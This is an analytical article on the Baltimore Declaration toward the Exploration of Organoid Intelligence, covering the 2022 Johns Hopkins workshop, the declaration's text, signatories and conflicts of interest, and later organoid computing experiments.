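# Thomas Hartung and the Baltimore Declaration toward the Exploration of Organoid Intelligence

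## How the idea led to the February 2022 workshop

The Baltimore Declaration toward the Exploration of Organoid Intelligence is a one-page statement in which participants in a February 2022 workshop at Johns Hopkins University call for research into learning and computing with lab-grown human brain tissue, and for attention to the ethical questions this raises. The journal *Frontiers in Science* published it on 28 February 2023, with the toxicologist Thomas Hartung as first author. Organoid intelligence (OI) is a proposed field that would connect brain organoids to computers and use them to learn, remember and compute. Hartung came to it from the problem of how to test drugs and chemicals without relying on animals.

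### Organoids, electrodes and closed loops

A brain organoid is a small three-dimensional culture of human brain cells grown from stem cells. Most laboratories start from induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs), which are adult cells, often from skin, reprogrammed so that they can become other cell types. The review *Using Human‐Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Derived Neurons on Microelectrode Arrays* traces the method to 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka and colleagues introduced four factors into mouse skin cells and obtained cells that could multiply and specialise like embryonic stem cells. The technique needs no embryo and lets researchers grow tissue that genetically matches a particular patient.

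Hartung's group developed a recipe for growing brain organoids, described in *A Human Brain Microphysiological System Derived from Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Pamies, Barrera and colleagues, 2016). The researchers turned skin cells into iPSCs and these into neural progenitors, the precursors of the brain's cell types. They put two million progenitors into each well of a six-well plate and kept the plate shaking in circles at 88 revolutions a minute, which made the cells clump into balls and stopped the balls from sticking together. After two days they switched to a nutrient medium that pushes the cells to specialise, and they kept the cultures going for up to eight weeks. One plate yielded about 500 organoids.

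These organoids were deliberately kept small, at about 310 micrometres in diameter. They have no blood supply, so oxygen and nutrients have to soak in from the surface, and the cells at the centre of a larger organoid would die unless they were supplied some other way.

At eight weeks about 70% of the cells were neurons and 19% were astrocytes, which support neurons. Others were oligodendrocytes, which wrap nerve fibres in myelin, an insulating sheath that speeds up signals. Myelin covered about 42% of the fibres. Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023), in *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, the longer research roadmap that accompanies the declaration, put the figure for a human brain at 50%. But they estimate that one such organoid, with fewer than 100,000 cells, is only about a three-millionth the size of a human brain.

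Researchers check whether the neurons in a culture are active by placing it on a microelectrode array (MEA), a set of tiny electrodes that can both record and stimulate. When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes briefly and a nearby electrode registers a spike. A pulse from an electrode can also make nearby neurons fire. Pamies and colleagues used their arrays only to record. They found spontaneous firing, but it was sparse. They drew their data from 25 electrodes, and in any one recording only 20 to 40% of those picked up more than one spike every 20 seconds. They wrote that the method needed more work.

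Recording and stimulation together make a closed loop possible. A computer reads the cells' activity, uses it as a command in a real or simulated environment, and sends the result back to the cells as new stimulation. In an open loop, the cells may get just as much stimulation, but their activity doesn't affect it.

### From toxicology to learning

By the time of the workshop, Hartung held the Doerenkamp-Zbinden chair of evidence-based toxicology at Johns Hopkins and directed the university's Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing. The case for his group's brain organoid came from toxicology. Pamies and colleagues argued that more than 90% of drugs fail in clinical trials despite extensive animal testing, in part because animals do not reflect human physiology. Earlier brain organoids were of limited use as a substitute because they varied too much in size and composition to allow a fair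 comparison between batches, whereas his group offered uniform ones. Hartung is also an inventor on a Johns Hopkins patent for producing brain organoids. *The Baltimore declaration toward the exploration of organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Smirnova and colleagues, 2023) discloses that the company AxoSim licenses the patent, and that he consults for AxoSim and receives a share of the royalties.

Organoids were a test system before Hartung considered them as possible computers. In *Scientists unveil plan to create biocomputers powered by human brain cells* (Hollender, 2023), he recalled that people kept asking him whether the organoids were thinking. He would tell them no, because the organoids were too tiny and, more importantly, had no input or output, "so what would they be thinking about?" Later he began to wonder what would happen if he supplied both, and he dates the birth of organoid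 intelligence to that thought.

Toxicologists also had a reason to pursue the idea. A pesticide might impair memory without killing neurons, and researchers can detect that kind of harm in a culture only if the culture has some measurable form of memory. Hartung gave Hollender this example and a medical one, in which researchers would compare memory formation in organoids from healthy people and from Alzheimer's patients, then try to repair the difference. Both uses need only a small, repeatable learning effect, not an organoid that outperforms a computer, so they are much less speculative than biological computing.

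This is Hartung's recollection, given to a science writer at the declaration's publisher, and should be read as the account of someone centrally involved. His colleague Lena Smirnova also traced OI to the standardised organoid from the Hopkins laboratory when she spoke at the workshop, according to *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* (Morales Pantoja, Smirnova and colleagues, 2023).

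### The two precedents

In his opening talk Hartung cited two earlier experiments as signs that the idea could work. Both used flat, single-layer cultures and not organoids.

He described the first as a robot that Steve Potter and colleagues had controlled with cultured rat cells in 2001, but this description combines two pieces of work. In *The Neurally Controlled Animat*, DeMarse, Wagenaar and colleagues (2001) connected rat cortical neurons on an electrode grid to a computer-generated animal in a virtual world, not to a physical robot. Patterns of activity across the culture moved the animal, and the computer returned electrical feedback about its movement.

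A year later, *The Neurally-controlled Artificial Animal* (DeMarse, Wagenaar and Potter, 2002) described neurons grown on a 60-channel array and linked to a Khepera II, a small wheeled robot. The robot was in a circular pen with eight infrared emitters around the edge. Its sensors measured its distance from the emitters, and the computer translated those distances into the timing of the pulses it sent back to the cells.

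By 2002 Potter's group had a working closed loop between living neurons and a machine, but this did not show that the neurons had learned anything. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* points out that the early cultures steered an animat or a robot without a specifically defined goal, so there was no way to score improvement. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes later cultures that controlled the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft and got better at keeping it stable.

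Hartung's second precedent came from Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that also sent people to the workshop. The task, a simplified version of the arcade game Pong in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball, had both a goal and a score. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues published the full results some months after the workshop in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), and the word "sentience" in the title soon drew objections.

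They grew about 800,000 mouse cortical cells, or about a million human cells derived from iPSCs, on each array. Eight electrodes supplied the input. The choice of electrode encoded the ball's height, and the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 a second, carried further information about its position. The software moved the paddle up in response to activity in a second area of the array and down in response to activity in a third.

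Pong has no inherent reward for a dish of neurons, so the experimenters had to choose signals for success and failure. They based them on the free energy principle, a theory that self-organising systems act to make their inputs less surprising. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same burst, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. If the theory is right, activity in the culture should shift toward patterns that avoid misses.

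Kagan and colleagues ran 399 sessions and compared the average rally in the first five minutes with the average over the next fifteen. In 239 of the sessions a culture received the game signals. The other 160 were controls:

- arrays that held nutrient medium but no cells
- cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball
- a simulation in which random noise drove the paddle

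Only the cultures that received the game signals improved. The human cultures started out performing worse than the cell-free arrays and ended up performing slightly better than the mouse cultures.

The experimenters varied the feedback in a further 486 sessions. Cultures that received the usual signals after hits and misses improved again. When the experimenters replaced those signals with silence, the cultures did not improve significantly over time. The cultures did worst when the experimenters removed feedback altogether, so that the ball bounced on after a miss. They still received the ball's position in those sessions, so that information was not enough for them to improve without feedback on their actions.

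This is much better evidence of learning than the animat provided, but the improvement appeared within a session and did not reliably carry over from one day to the next. Kagan and colleagues attributed this to their choice of cortical cells, which are not specialised for long-term memory. They also called some of their conclusions tentative because the stimulation differed between conditions. The lack of carry-over is probably the more serious problem for a field that hopes to store and process information in living tissue.

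Hartung told Hollender that repeating the Pong result with organoids would be enough to meet the basic definition of OI. The closest work at the time of the workshop came from Alysson Muotri's laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, which had used the electrical rhythms of organoids to make a robot walk. But Smirnova and colleagues knew of no work that used brain organoids as learning systems, so no known experiment yet met the definition.

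### The workshop

The First Organoid Intelligence Workshop, subtitled "Forming an OI Community", ran from 22 to 24 February 2022. It took place entirely online, although the declaration is named after Baltimore, the home of Johns Hopkins. Hartung told the participants that his team had been developing the idea for two years along four tracks, and the programme followed the same four.

| Track | Speakers | Subjects |
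|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Jeffrey Kahn, Debra Mathews and J. Lomax Boyd (Johns Hopkins) | Patients' attitudes to organoid research; early public engagement |
| Organoids | Alysson Muotri and Karl Wahlin (UC San Diego), Lena Smirnova (Johns Hopkins) | Brain-wave-like activity in organoids; retinal organoids as a source of sensory input; the biology OI needs |
| Electrophysiology | David Gracias (Johns Hopkins), John Rogers (Northwestern), Tim Harris (Janelia Research Campus and Johns Hopkins), Tzahi Cohen-Karni (Carnegie Mellon) | Soft and three-dimensional electrodes; silicon probes that can record for over a year |
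| Data analysis | Brian Caffo and Alex Szalay (Johns Hopkins), Fang Han (University of Washington) | Repeatable measurement; machine learning; very large shared data sets |

Ed Schlesinger, dean of the university's Whiting School of Engineering, also gave an address. Morales Pantoja and colleagues describe talks by 16 people, including Schlesinger, Hartung and the publisher's representative. Ten of the 16 held posts at Johns Hopkins. The attendees were more varied and included a scientist from the US Food and Drug Administration. Still, the workshop was more a Hopkins effort to find partners than a meeting of an existing field.

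Much of the electrophysiology track dealt with the difficulty of recording from round organoids with flat electrode arrays. These arrays suit flat cultures, but they touch only the bottom of an organoid and miss most of its tissue. Gracias presented a shell of electrodes that folds up around the organoid, like a miniature version of the cap doctors use to record brain waves from the scalp. The shell gives a cleaner signal and follows activity around the organoid in three dimensions. Wahlin added that a brain needs sensory input to develop a higher level of connectivity, so an isolated organoid may need such input as well as a good connection to a computer.

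Working groups met on the second day and summarised their discussions on the third. All four groups wanted consistent terminology. The organoid group complained that researchers can publish with little or no documentation of an organoid's basic characteristics, which makes results hard to compare. The electrophysiology group looked for a well-defined problem to set an organoid. One candidate was recognising the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection that computer scientists use to test image recognition. Nobody had yet managed this task even with flat cultures. The ethics group's first question was whether organoids could become conscious.

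Accounts of who paid for the workshop differ slightly. Hartung and colleagues list Hartung's centre, the Whiting School, the Transatlantic Think Tank for Toxicology and the publisher Frontiers as financial supporters. Morales Pantoja and colleagues say the money came through the think tank from the Doerenkamp-Zbinden Foundation, after which Hartung's chair is named, and describe the Whiting School and Frontiers as co-hosts. An internal Johns Hopkins grant had helped pay for the preliminary work.

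On either account, Frontiers did more than publish the papers. Fred Fenter, its chief executive editor, opened the workshop and presented the OI article as an inaugural piece for the company's new flagship journal, *Frontiers in Science*. Hartung was field chief editor of another Frontiers journal, *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, which later published the workshop report. Publication there is therefore weak evidence of what outsiders thought of the idea, though these ties don't make the science wrong.

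Smirnova and colleagues present their research programme as having developed out of the workshop and the declaration, but the organisers had sent participants an early draft of the article before the first talk. The meeting may well have changed that draft.

The participants agreed on the declaration and suggested repeating the workshop regularly, so that it might grow into a conference and possibly a scientific society. They also supported a dedicated journal, with Frontiers in OI serving in the meantime. Morales Pantoja and colleagues saw the basis for a centre or network in the growing capacity at Johns Hopkins and elsewhere. They end their report by urging governments and companies to fund such programmes, which had not yet received money.

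## What the declaration says and who signed it

*The Baltimore declaration toward the exploration of organoid intelligence*, which the participants agreed on, has six paragraphs. Its first keyword is "manifesto", which is a fair description. The signatories give reasons to work on OI and ask others to join them. The declaration contains no data, and its only reference is to the roadmap.

### The call, the promises and the obstacles

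In the opening paragraph, the signatories call on "the international scientific community" to explore what human brain organoids can contribute to brain research and to new forms of computing, while addressing the ethical implications. The text contains no specific requests to funders, regulators, journals or the committees that approve research.

Next they explain that they chose the name "organoid intelligence" to match "artificial intelligence", which they describe as enabling computers to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. The match is loose, because their description of AI depends on what a machine can do, whereas OI is a research approach, and no organoid has to perform any particular task for the name to apply. Smirnova and colleagues describe the parallel differently in the roadmap, *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, where they write that AI aims to make computers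 more like brains, while OI will explore how to make a brain cell culture more like a computer. They also warn that words such as "intelligence" and "consciousness" do not transfer directly from people to simple cell cultures. The declaration contains no such warning, although its later phrase "pseudo-cognitive capabilities" hints at one.

The third paragraph lists four benefits:

- a better understanding of memory and learning
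- biological and hybrid computers that overcome limitations of silicon
- advances in interfaces between brains and machines
- better models of, and treatments for, dementia and similar diseases

The declaration combines cautious verbs ("could", "holds promise") with strong adjectives ("game-changing", "unparalleled"). The signatories don't specify which limitations of silicon they mean. Smirnova and colleagues mainly mean energy use and the number of examples a system needs to learn a task, but their figures describe whole human brains, not organoids.

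The list omits chemical safety testing, the problem that led Hartung to the idea. It also doesn't mention replacing laboratory animals, although twelve of the signatories work at a centre devoted to that. These uses may have seemed too narrow for a general appeal, but leaving them out gives more weight to the more speculative parts of the programme.

The signatories concede in the fourth paragraph that all this depends on breakthroughs nobody has made yet. Stem cell scientists and bioengineers would have to recreate brain architectures. Engineers would have to build interfaces that deliver signals to organoids, measure the response and feed the result back. Data scientists would need new machine learning methods to interpret the recordings. These three needs match three of the workshop's four tracks, and the next paragraph, on ethics, matches the fourth. The signatories set no milestones,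 such as an organoid size or a task for an organoid to master.

The Baltimore Declaration closes by inviting other scientists to join the signatories, and describes the challenges as "daunting". In the workshop report, which came out on the same day and has almost the same authors, Morales Pantoja and colleagues conclude that the technical elements "seem to be within reach". The report probably sounds more optimistic because this remark is part of an appeal for money.

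### The ethical paragraph

In the fifth paragraph, the signatories ask researchers to watch for any chance that an organoid might become conscious, even in part, and to "mitigate and safeguard against this". Taken literally, this is demanding, because even the possibility of partial consciousness is enough to require action.

But a researcher could not tell from the text when that possibility had arisen. The declaration does not define consciousness, provide a test for it, or set a threshold of size or activity above which extra care is due. It also includes no rule for stopping an experiment, names no body that would decide, and sets no date for settling these questions.

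They call the ethical challenges "largely unexplored", which undersells the work that already existed. Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, had proposed a threshold two years before the workshop. Some estimates put the start of consciousness in a human fetus at around 25 weeks of gestation, but Koplin and Savulescu thought the evidence too uncertain to rule out 20 weeks. They suggested that researchers treat an organoid as possibly conscious once it resembles the brain of a 20-week fetus. Research could continue beyond that point under six conditions:

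- The purpose is important enough to outweigh the expected harm, including harm to the organoids.
- Non-conscious material would not do the job.
- The researchers use as few organoids as they can.
- The organoids have no greater capacity for suffering than the research requires.
- The design keeps suffering to a minimum.
- The research inflicts no severe long-term suffering, unless some critically important purpose requires it.

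Smirnova and colleagues cite this proposal in the roadmap, so the drafters of the declaration knew of it. They may have had reason not to adopt such a threshold, because organoids develop unevenly. According to the roadmap, organoids after ten weeks in culture show some features, such as myelin, that appear in a fetus only after 20 weeks. Yet they have fewer than 100,000 cells, while the neocortical part of a fetal brain has about three billion at 12 weeks. An organoid can therefore be past the threshold on one measure and far below it on another. Koplin and Savulescu called the comparison with fetuses coarse, and hoped for a measure based on the electrical response to magnetic stimulation. But the difficulty of choosing a threshold doesn't justify the declaration's failure to say who should choose one, and by when.

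The signatories also treat consciousness only as something to prevent. If a laboratory concluded that one of its organoids was probably conscious, "mitigate" might mean easing the organoid's suffering or reducing its consciousness. Destroying the organoid would arguably count as safeguarding. The Baltimore Declaration does not specify whether the organoid would have a claim to pain relief, care or continued existence.

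Koplin and Savulescu argue that a merely conscious organoid would have an interest in avoiding suffering but no absolute right to life, whereas even a painless death could harm a self-aware one. They thought such advanced abilities were unlikely in an organoid that cannot interact with its surroundings. OI researchers plan to provide that interaction, so their work falls among the harder cases, in which researchers might owe an organoid a stimulating environment or even company. J. Lomax Boyd, one of the signatories, later examined how anyone could establish that an organoid has interests of its own, in *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* (2024).

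The declaration mentions cell donors in one sentence, which places their rights and interests "among other important considerations", and it never uses the word "consent". The workshop's ethics group had asked more specifically whether researchers must tell donors about a health problem found in their organoids, and whether donors keep any rights when researchers use the cells in ways the consent form did not cover. Debra Mathews had also presented a study based on 60 interviews with patients, which recommended asking donors for consent again as the research goes on.

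The paragraph ends with a call for "stringent, ongoing discussions" that lead toward an accepted ethical framework, involve all relevant stakeholders and take account of public values. Because these discussions are to run alongside the research, researchers don't have to wait for the framework before starting experiments. The signatories don't say who would convene the discussions, whose acceptance counts, or what should happen if the public dislikes the whole idea. The workshop again went further than the declaration, which omits Morales Pantoja and colleagues' call for clear lines between permissible research and research that nobody should pursue.

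### The signatories and their interests

The declaration has 43 authors, 27 of whom list a post at Johns Hopkins. Of the other 16, nine work elsewhere in the United States, three in Britain, two in Australia, and one each in Luxembourg and Spain. The table groups them by listed affiliation, with Timothy Harris, who also works at the Janelia Research Campus, under Johns Hopkins.

| Field or workplace | Johns Hopkins | Elsewhere |
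|---|---|---|
| Hartung's Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing | 12 | 0 |
| Engineering and applied physics | 8 | 2 |
| Ophthalmology and neurology | 4 | 1 |
| Statistics and computer science | 2 | 1 |
| Other life sciences and chemistry | 0 | 7 |
| Ethics and philosophy | 1 | 1 |
| Companies | 0 | 4 |

The two signatories in ethics and philosophy are Boyd, of the Berman Institute of Bioethics at Johns Hopkins, and Frederic Gilbert, of the philosophy programme at the University of Tasmania. Neither was an outsider, since Johns Hopkins organised the workshop and Gilbert had already published with Brett Kagan, the signatory from Cortical Labs. Their paper, *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World* (Kagan, Duc and colleagues, 2022), responded to proposals for regulating neural organoids.

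The signatories call themselves "the participants" of the workshop, but at least ten people whom Morales Pantoja and colleagues name as participants did not sign. They include Jeffrey Kahn, the director of the Berman Institute, who had introduced the ethics track; Mathews; the neuroethicist Karen Rommelfanger; the engineer John Rogers; and Suzanne Fitzpatrick of the US Food and Drug Administration. Only two of the five named participants with posts in ethics or philosophy signed. The reasons are not public, and the missing signatures are weak evidence of disagreement, since Kahn co-wrote both the roadmap and the workshop report.

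Seven signatories declare commercial interests. Four of them have ties to AxoSim. Besides Hartung, with his patent royalties and consultancy, they are Lena Smirnova, who also consults for the company, and its employees Ben Cappiello and J. Lowry Curley. The other three are:

- **Kagan**, who works for Cortical Labs, owns shares in it and is an inventor on related patents
- **Jens Schwamborn**, who co-founded OrganoTherapeutics, the licensee of a University of Luxembourg patent on midbrain organoids that lists him as an inventor
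- **Alysson Muotri**, who co-founded and part-owns Tismoo, a company that works on genetic analysis and brain organoids with a focus on autism

The fourth signatory from a company, Monica Metea, owns an electrophysiology consultancy and declares that it has no conflicting ties.

Such interests are common in research close to biotechnology, and the signatories disclose them. They probably matter more in a manifesto than in an experimental paper, because readers cannot check a promise of "world-changing" benefits against data. If OI grew as the signatories hope, demand for organoids and systems that connect them to computers would presumably grow too.

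### Three papers on one day

Frontiers published the declaration, the roadmap and the workshop report on the same day, 28 February 2023. The three papers cite one another, but they are not separate endorsements of OI, since 18 of the roadmap's 21 authors and 41 of the workshop report's 42 signed the declaration.

Formally, the declaration is an editorial on the roadmap. Hartung, Smirnova and Itzy Morales Pantoja drafted it, and all three also co-wrote the roadmap, so it is not the second opinion readers might expect from an editorial. The other signatories reviewed and approved the final version.

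| Paper | Type and journal | Received | Accepted | Editors and reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | Lead article, *Frontiers in Science* | 11 August 2022 | 7 February 2023 | Editor: Arti Ahluwalia (Pisa). Reviewers: Karl Friston (University College London), Gary Miller (Columbia) |
| Declaration | Editorial, *Frontiers in Science* | 12 October 2022 | 23 November 2022 | The journal's editorial office |
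| Workshop report | Review, *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* | 5 December 2022 | 8 February 2023 | Editor: Huixiao Hong (US Food and Drug Administration). Reviewers: Hui Liu (Bremen), Jonathan Andrew Miller (Onto Innovation) |

The journal accepted the editorial almost eleven weeks before the article it discusses. The journal also received the roadmap two months before the declaration that supposedly led to it, so the two texts most likely developed at the same time.

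*The Baltimore declaration toward the exploration of organoid intelligence* names no outside reviewers. Aston University, where two of the signatories work, lists it as peer-reviewed in its research catalogue, but the journal credits only its own editorial office with the review. Lee Baker edited the text on that office's behalf. This is reasonable for a statement of opinion that invites others to take part, since referees could hardly test it, but it means the declaration is not evidence that OI will work.

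Morales Pantoja and colleagues reprint the declaration in a box, with small differences. The reprint has discussions "with the aim of producing" an accepted ethical framework, which is slightly firmer than the editorial's "toward" one. It also mentions technologies that allow researchers "to and understand" organoids. A verb is evidently missing, so the box may preserve an earlier draft.

### What the signatures commit anyone to

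The declaration is a signed editorial, so it binds its signatories only morally and does not bind other scientists at all. A publisher's note attributes the claims to the authors alone and not necessarily to their institutions, so Johns Hopkins and Cortical Labs took on no obligation when their staff signed. The signatories set up no committee or reporting system. Funders, journals and research ethics committees could enforce limits, but none of them is a party to the declaration.

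Koplin and Savulescu found that regulations in Australia and the United States protected tissue donors but set no limits based on the moral status of the organoids.

All 43 authors signed the statement that they "must" watch for consciousness and guard against it, so critics can quote it to any signatory who trains organoids without looking for signs of consciousness. But the duty is so vague that it is hard to breach. A team that briefly considered the question and decided its organoids were too simple to be conscious could claim to have complied.

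The drafters later credited the declaration with a stronger commitment than it contains. In *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova (2024) summarize it as a call for exploring OI while "embedding ethics at each step of the way". The workshop report has a similar passage about making ethicists part of research teams, but the declaration does not. The same article asks how researchers could anticipate or preclude consciousness in organoids, and at what level of complexity the issue arises. Setting a threshold would have required answering these questions, which the drafters still listed as open almost a year after the declaration was published.

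## The research programme and how far it has got

The roadmap, *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, contains the figures and technical plan that the declaration lacks. In it, Smirnova and colleagues argue that brains need far less energy and data than machines, and they set out the steps by which organoids might achieve the same efficiency.

### The efficiency argument

Smirnova and colleagues compare the human brain with Frontier, a machine in Tennessee that was the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2022. Frontier performs about 1.1 billion billion arithmetic operations a second and draws 21 megawatts. They estimate that a brain runs at about the same speed on 20 watts, which would make it roughly a million times more energy-efficient. Unlike Frontier's measured speed, the brain's is an estimate, because neurons don't do arithmetic in steps that anyone can count. The researchers also concede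 that brains and machines perform "quite different tasks".

They find that people also need less data than machines. People need about 10 examples to learn to judge whether two things are the same or different, whereas in 2018 even 10 million were not enough for a machine.

Smirnova and colleagues then multiply the two advantages and conclude that a machine needs 10¹⁰ times as much energy to learn a new task. But a million times a million is 10¹², and they don't explain the missing factor of 100. The calculation also assumes that a person and a machine spend the same time on each example. Machines usually process examples much faster, which would shrink the gap.

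Their own best example gives a far smaller number. AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, trained for four weeks on 50 graphics processors and used about 4 × 10¹⁰ joules. An active adult's body uses roughly that much in a decade, and a top player may well spend a decade learning the game. By these figures, AlphaGo used about as much energy as the player's whole body and about six times as much as the player's brain.

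The larger numbers have nonetheless spread. Agarwal (2025), in *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*, cites Johns Hopkins data as suggesting that biocomputing could cut AI's energy use by "1 million to 10 billion times". The ends of that range match the roadmap's ratios, which did not come from measurements of organoids.

In the roadmap, Smirnova and colleagues warn that the comparisons are only illustrations and that an OI system's power demand would be very different, because cell culture uses so much energy relative to a small organoid. By a rough calculation, if speed and power both scaled with size, an organoid one three-millionth the size of a brain would run on about 7 microwatts and do the work of a silicon machine that draws 7 watts. An incubator, pumps and amplifiers that together drew more than 7 watts per organoid would cancel that advantage.

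Some of Smirnova and colleagues' claims about AI have dated badly. They wrote that energy use prevented AI from matching people at complex tasks such as driving, and that large companies were beginning to reach the limits of machine learning. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, and AI has kept improving quickly. Their statement that computers cannot process information in parallel was already wrong in 2023, since Frontier does so. The worry about energy has held up better. According to Agarwal, training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, used just under 1,300 megawatt-hours, more than 100 times the roadmap's figure for AlphaGo.

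### The technical plan

Smirnova and colleagues want organoids of about 10 million cells, at least a hundred times as many as the Hopkins organoids had. Even these would be about one thirty-thousandth the size of a human brain. The New York Times (2025) describes organoids of up to two million cells in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard, where the oldest organoids are seven years old.

An organoid with a hundred times as many cells at the same density would be more than four times as wide. Without a blood supply, nutrients could not reach its centre, because they soak only about 300 micrometres into the tissue. The plan is to run tiny fluid channels through or around the organoid in place of blood vessels. The channels could also deliver neurotransmitters to chosen spots, giving researchers a chemical input alongside electrical pulses.

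The roadmap favours recording with the electrode shells that David Gracias presented at the workshop. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that fits organoids 480 to 600 micrometres across and adapts as they grow. Such shells can stimulate as well as record. *Neuromodulation in neural organoids with shell MEAs* reports that currents of 20 to 30 microamperes raised the neurons' firing rate in the five seconds after a pulse, compared with the five seconds before.

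A shell reaches only an organoid's surface. To record from inside, researchers could use Neuropixels, needle-like silicon probes designed for animal brains. Smirnova and colleagues calculate that a four-pronged probe would displace about 1.5% of a one-millimetre organoid and come within range of about 14% of its cells. But most neurons are silent most of the time, and even the best probes detect fewer than 1% of the neurons within range.

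Smirnova and colleagues say an organoid has learned if it gives a certain response to a certain stimulus more often than before and keeps doing so. This definition is broad, because the response doesn't have to be correct or useful.

Training an organoid to do a specific task is harder and requires a closed loop. Engineers train an artificial network by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it. Nobody can do this in living tissue, so OI researchers must provide feedback and let the tissue reorganise itself. In Spichak (2026), *Biocomputing*, FinalSpark co-founder Fred Jordan calls training the field's biggest challenge. His Swiss company rents remote access to organoids. Unlike an artificial network, whose connections stay fixed until someone changes them, an organoid keeps firing even without input.

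In the last stage of the plan, researchers would link organoids. They would start with two, one to receive complex input and one to drive an output, then add a retinal organoid that responds to light, and eventually build networks. According to *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, one reason to link organoids is that single ones typically develop no long-range connections and remain immature. The University of Tokyo's *What are neural organoids?* describes a method in which researchers place organoids in neighbouring chambers of a chip. Within two weeks, the organoids' nerve fibres grow through a narrow channel and form a bundle that connects them.

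### Reading an organoid's response

In 2023, Feng Guo, a biomedical engineer at Indiana University, and his colleagues published one of the first attempts to compute with an organoid, using a system called Brainoware. They converted audio clips of eight people saying vowels into electrical pulses, sent the pulses to an organoid, and recorded its activity. A computer then learned to classify the clips from that activity.

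Engineers call this reservoir computing. The reservoir is a complicated system whose reactions to inputs can make them easier to tell apart, and engineers train only the simple program that reads those reactions. In Brainoware, that program was logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, according to *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* reports that accuracy improved from about 51% to 78%. Training took two days. In a second task, predicting the course of a chaotic equation, the system scored 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

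The organoid was probably more than a passive filter, since its connections changed during training. But the learning was unsupervised. Repeated stimulation changed the tissue, which received no feedback on whether the computer had classified a recording correctly.

Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026), in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, ran a similar experiment with a much more informative control. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across the 26 letters of the Braille alphabet, ten times at each of five depths, which gave 1,300 recordings. The researchers divided the sensor's surface into eight regions and assigned each to one of the eight electrodes under an organoid. They encoded the sensor's readings in the number, strength, length and timing of the pulses. A computer counted the spikes at each electrode over the next half second. A support vector machine,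 a standard classification program, then used the eight counts to identify the letter.

The program was 59%, 62% and 67% accurate when it read three organoids separately, and 83% accurate when it combined their responses. Guessing would have been right 3.85% of the time. The organoids all received the same pulses, but they were not working as a network.

Liu and colleagues then left out the organoids and gave the program the pulse settings directly, and it scored 82%. A single organoid had therefore lost much of the information about the letter, and using three made up for the loss. It is uncertain why three organoids did better, according to the publisher's press release, *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026). One obvious possibility is that the program had 24 numbers to use instead of eight.

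The case for the organoids rests on a further test, in which the researchers corrupted half of the channels.

| Corruption | Pulse settings only | Three organoids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 83% |
| Gaussian noise | 55% | 83% |
| Uniform noise | 67% | 82% |
| Missing data | 59% | 72% |
| Outliers | 65% | 68% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the organoids are not redundant because they make the system more robust. The table is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the researchers corrupted the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the organoids never received noisy input. Three responses to the same pulses also contain overlapping information, which helps any program that loses part of its data. A fairer control would have given the program three separately corrupted copies of the pulse settings.

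The computer named the Braille letters, although McRae (2026) was headlined *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*. The organoids did not improve at the task, and Liu and colleagues did not set out to train them.

### Changing the tissue itself

Other groups have looked for lasting change in the organoids. In *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks*, Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues (2025) studied the Hopkins organoids for up to 14 weeks to see whether they have the machinery that learning requires.

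Part of that machinery is a group of genes that neurons switch on rapidly when they process information. The roadmap had proposed growing organoids in which 10 to 30% of neurons switch on these genes in response to input, as in brain regions involved in memory. Alam El Din and colleagues found that most of the genes they tested became more active as the organoids matured, and that a drug that excites neurons increased the activity of some of them further. However, they measured the overall level of gene activity, not the share of neurons that respond.

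Waves of activity first appeared at four weeks and became more synchronised by eight, but organoids of 10 to 13 weeks fired in bursts less often than those of six to nine weeks. Blocking one type of receptor for the neurotransmitter glutamate, a type that also matters for memory in the brain, stopped the bursts.

At 14 weeks, the researchers delivered four rounds of theta-burst stimulation 13 minutes apart, using a pattern of pulses known to strengthen connections between neurons. In each culture they aimed 32 electrodes at a single neuron. They report short-term and long-term strengthening and weakening of connections. The computer only delivered the pulses and analysed the recordings. The organoids had no task, so the study supports only the modest claim in its title, that they have the building blocks of learning.

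Yoshiho Ikeuchi's group at the University of Tokyo has experimented with linked organoids, as Starr (2026) reports in *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish*. The researchers put one, two or three organoids on electrode chips and gave them more than two weeks to connect. They then stimulated two sites 100 times each, every day for two weeks. In the groups of three, each site was on a different organoid, and the researchers recorded from the third. They used a machine learning program to try to identify from the recording which site they had stimulated.

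The group had deliberately picked sites whose effects were hard to distinguish, so the program began at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. It improved only with the three-organoid networks, whose responses also became faster and more stable. Three-organoid networks that received no daily stimulation did not show these changes. Because the tissue itself had changed, this is better evidence of learning than the Braille result, at least by the roadmap's definition. But the organoids received no reward or correction, and the program still had to interpret their activity.

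The arrangement of the stimulation sites, rather than the number of organoids, could explain the result. With one or two organoids, both sites were on the same piece of tissue, whereas the groups of three had a separate route for each signal.

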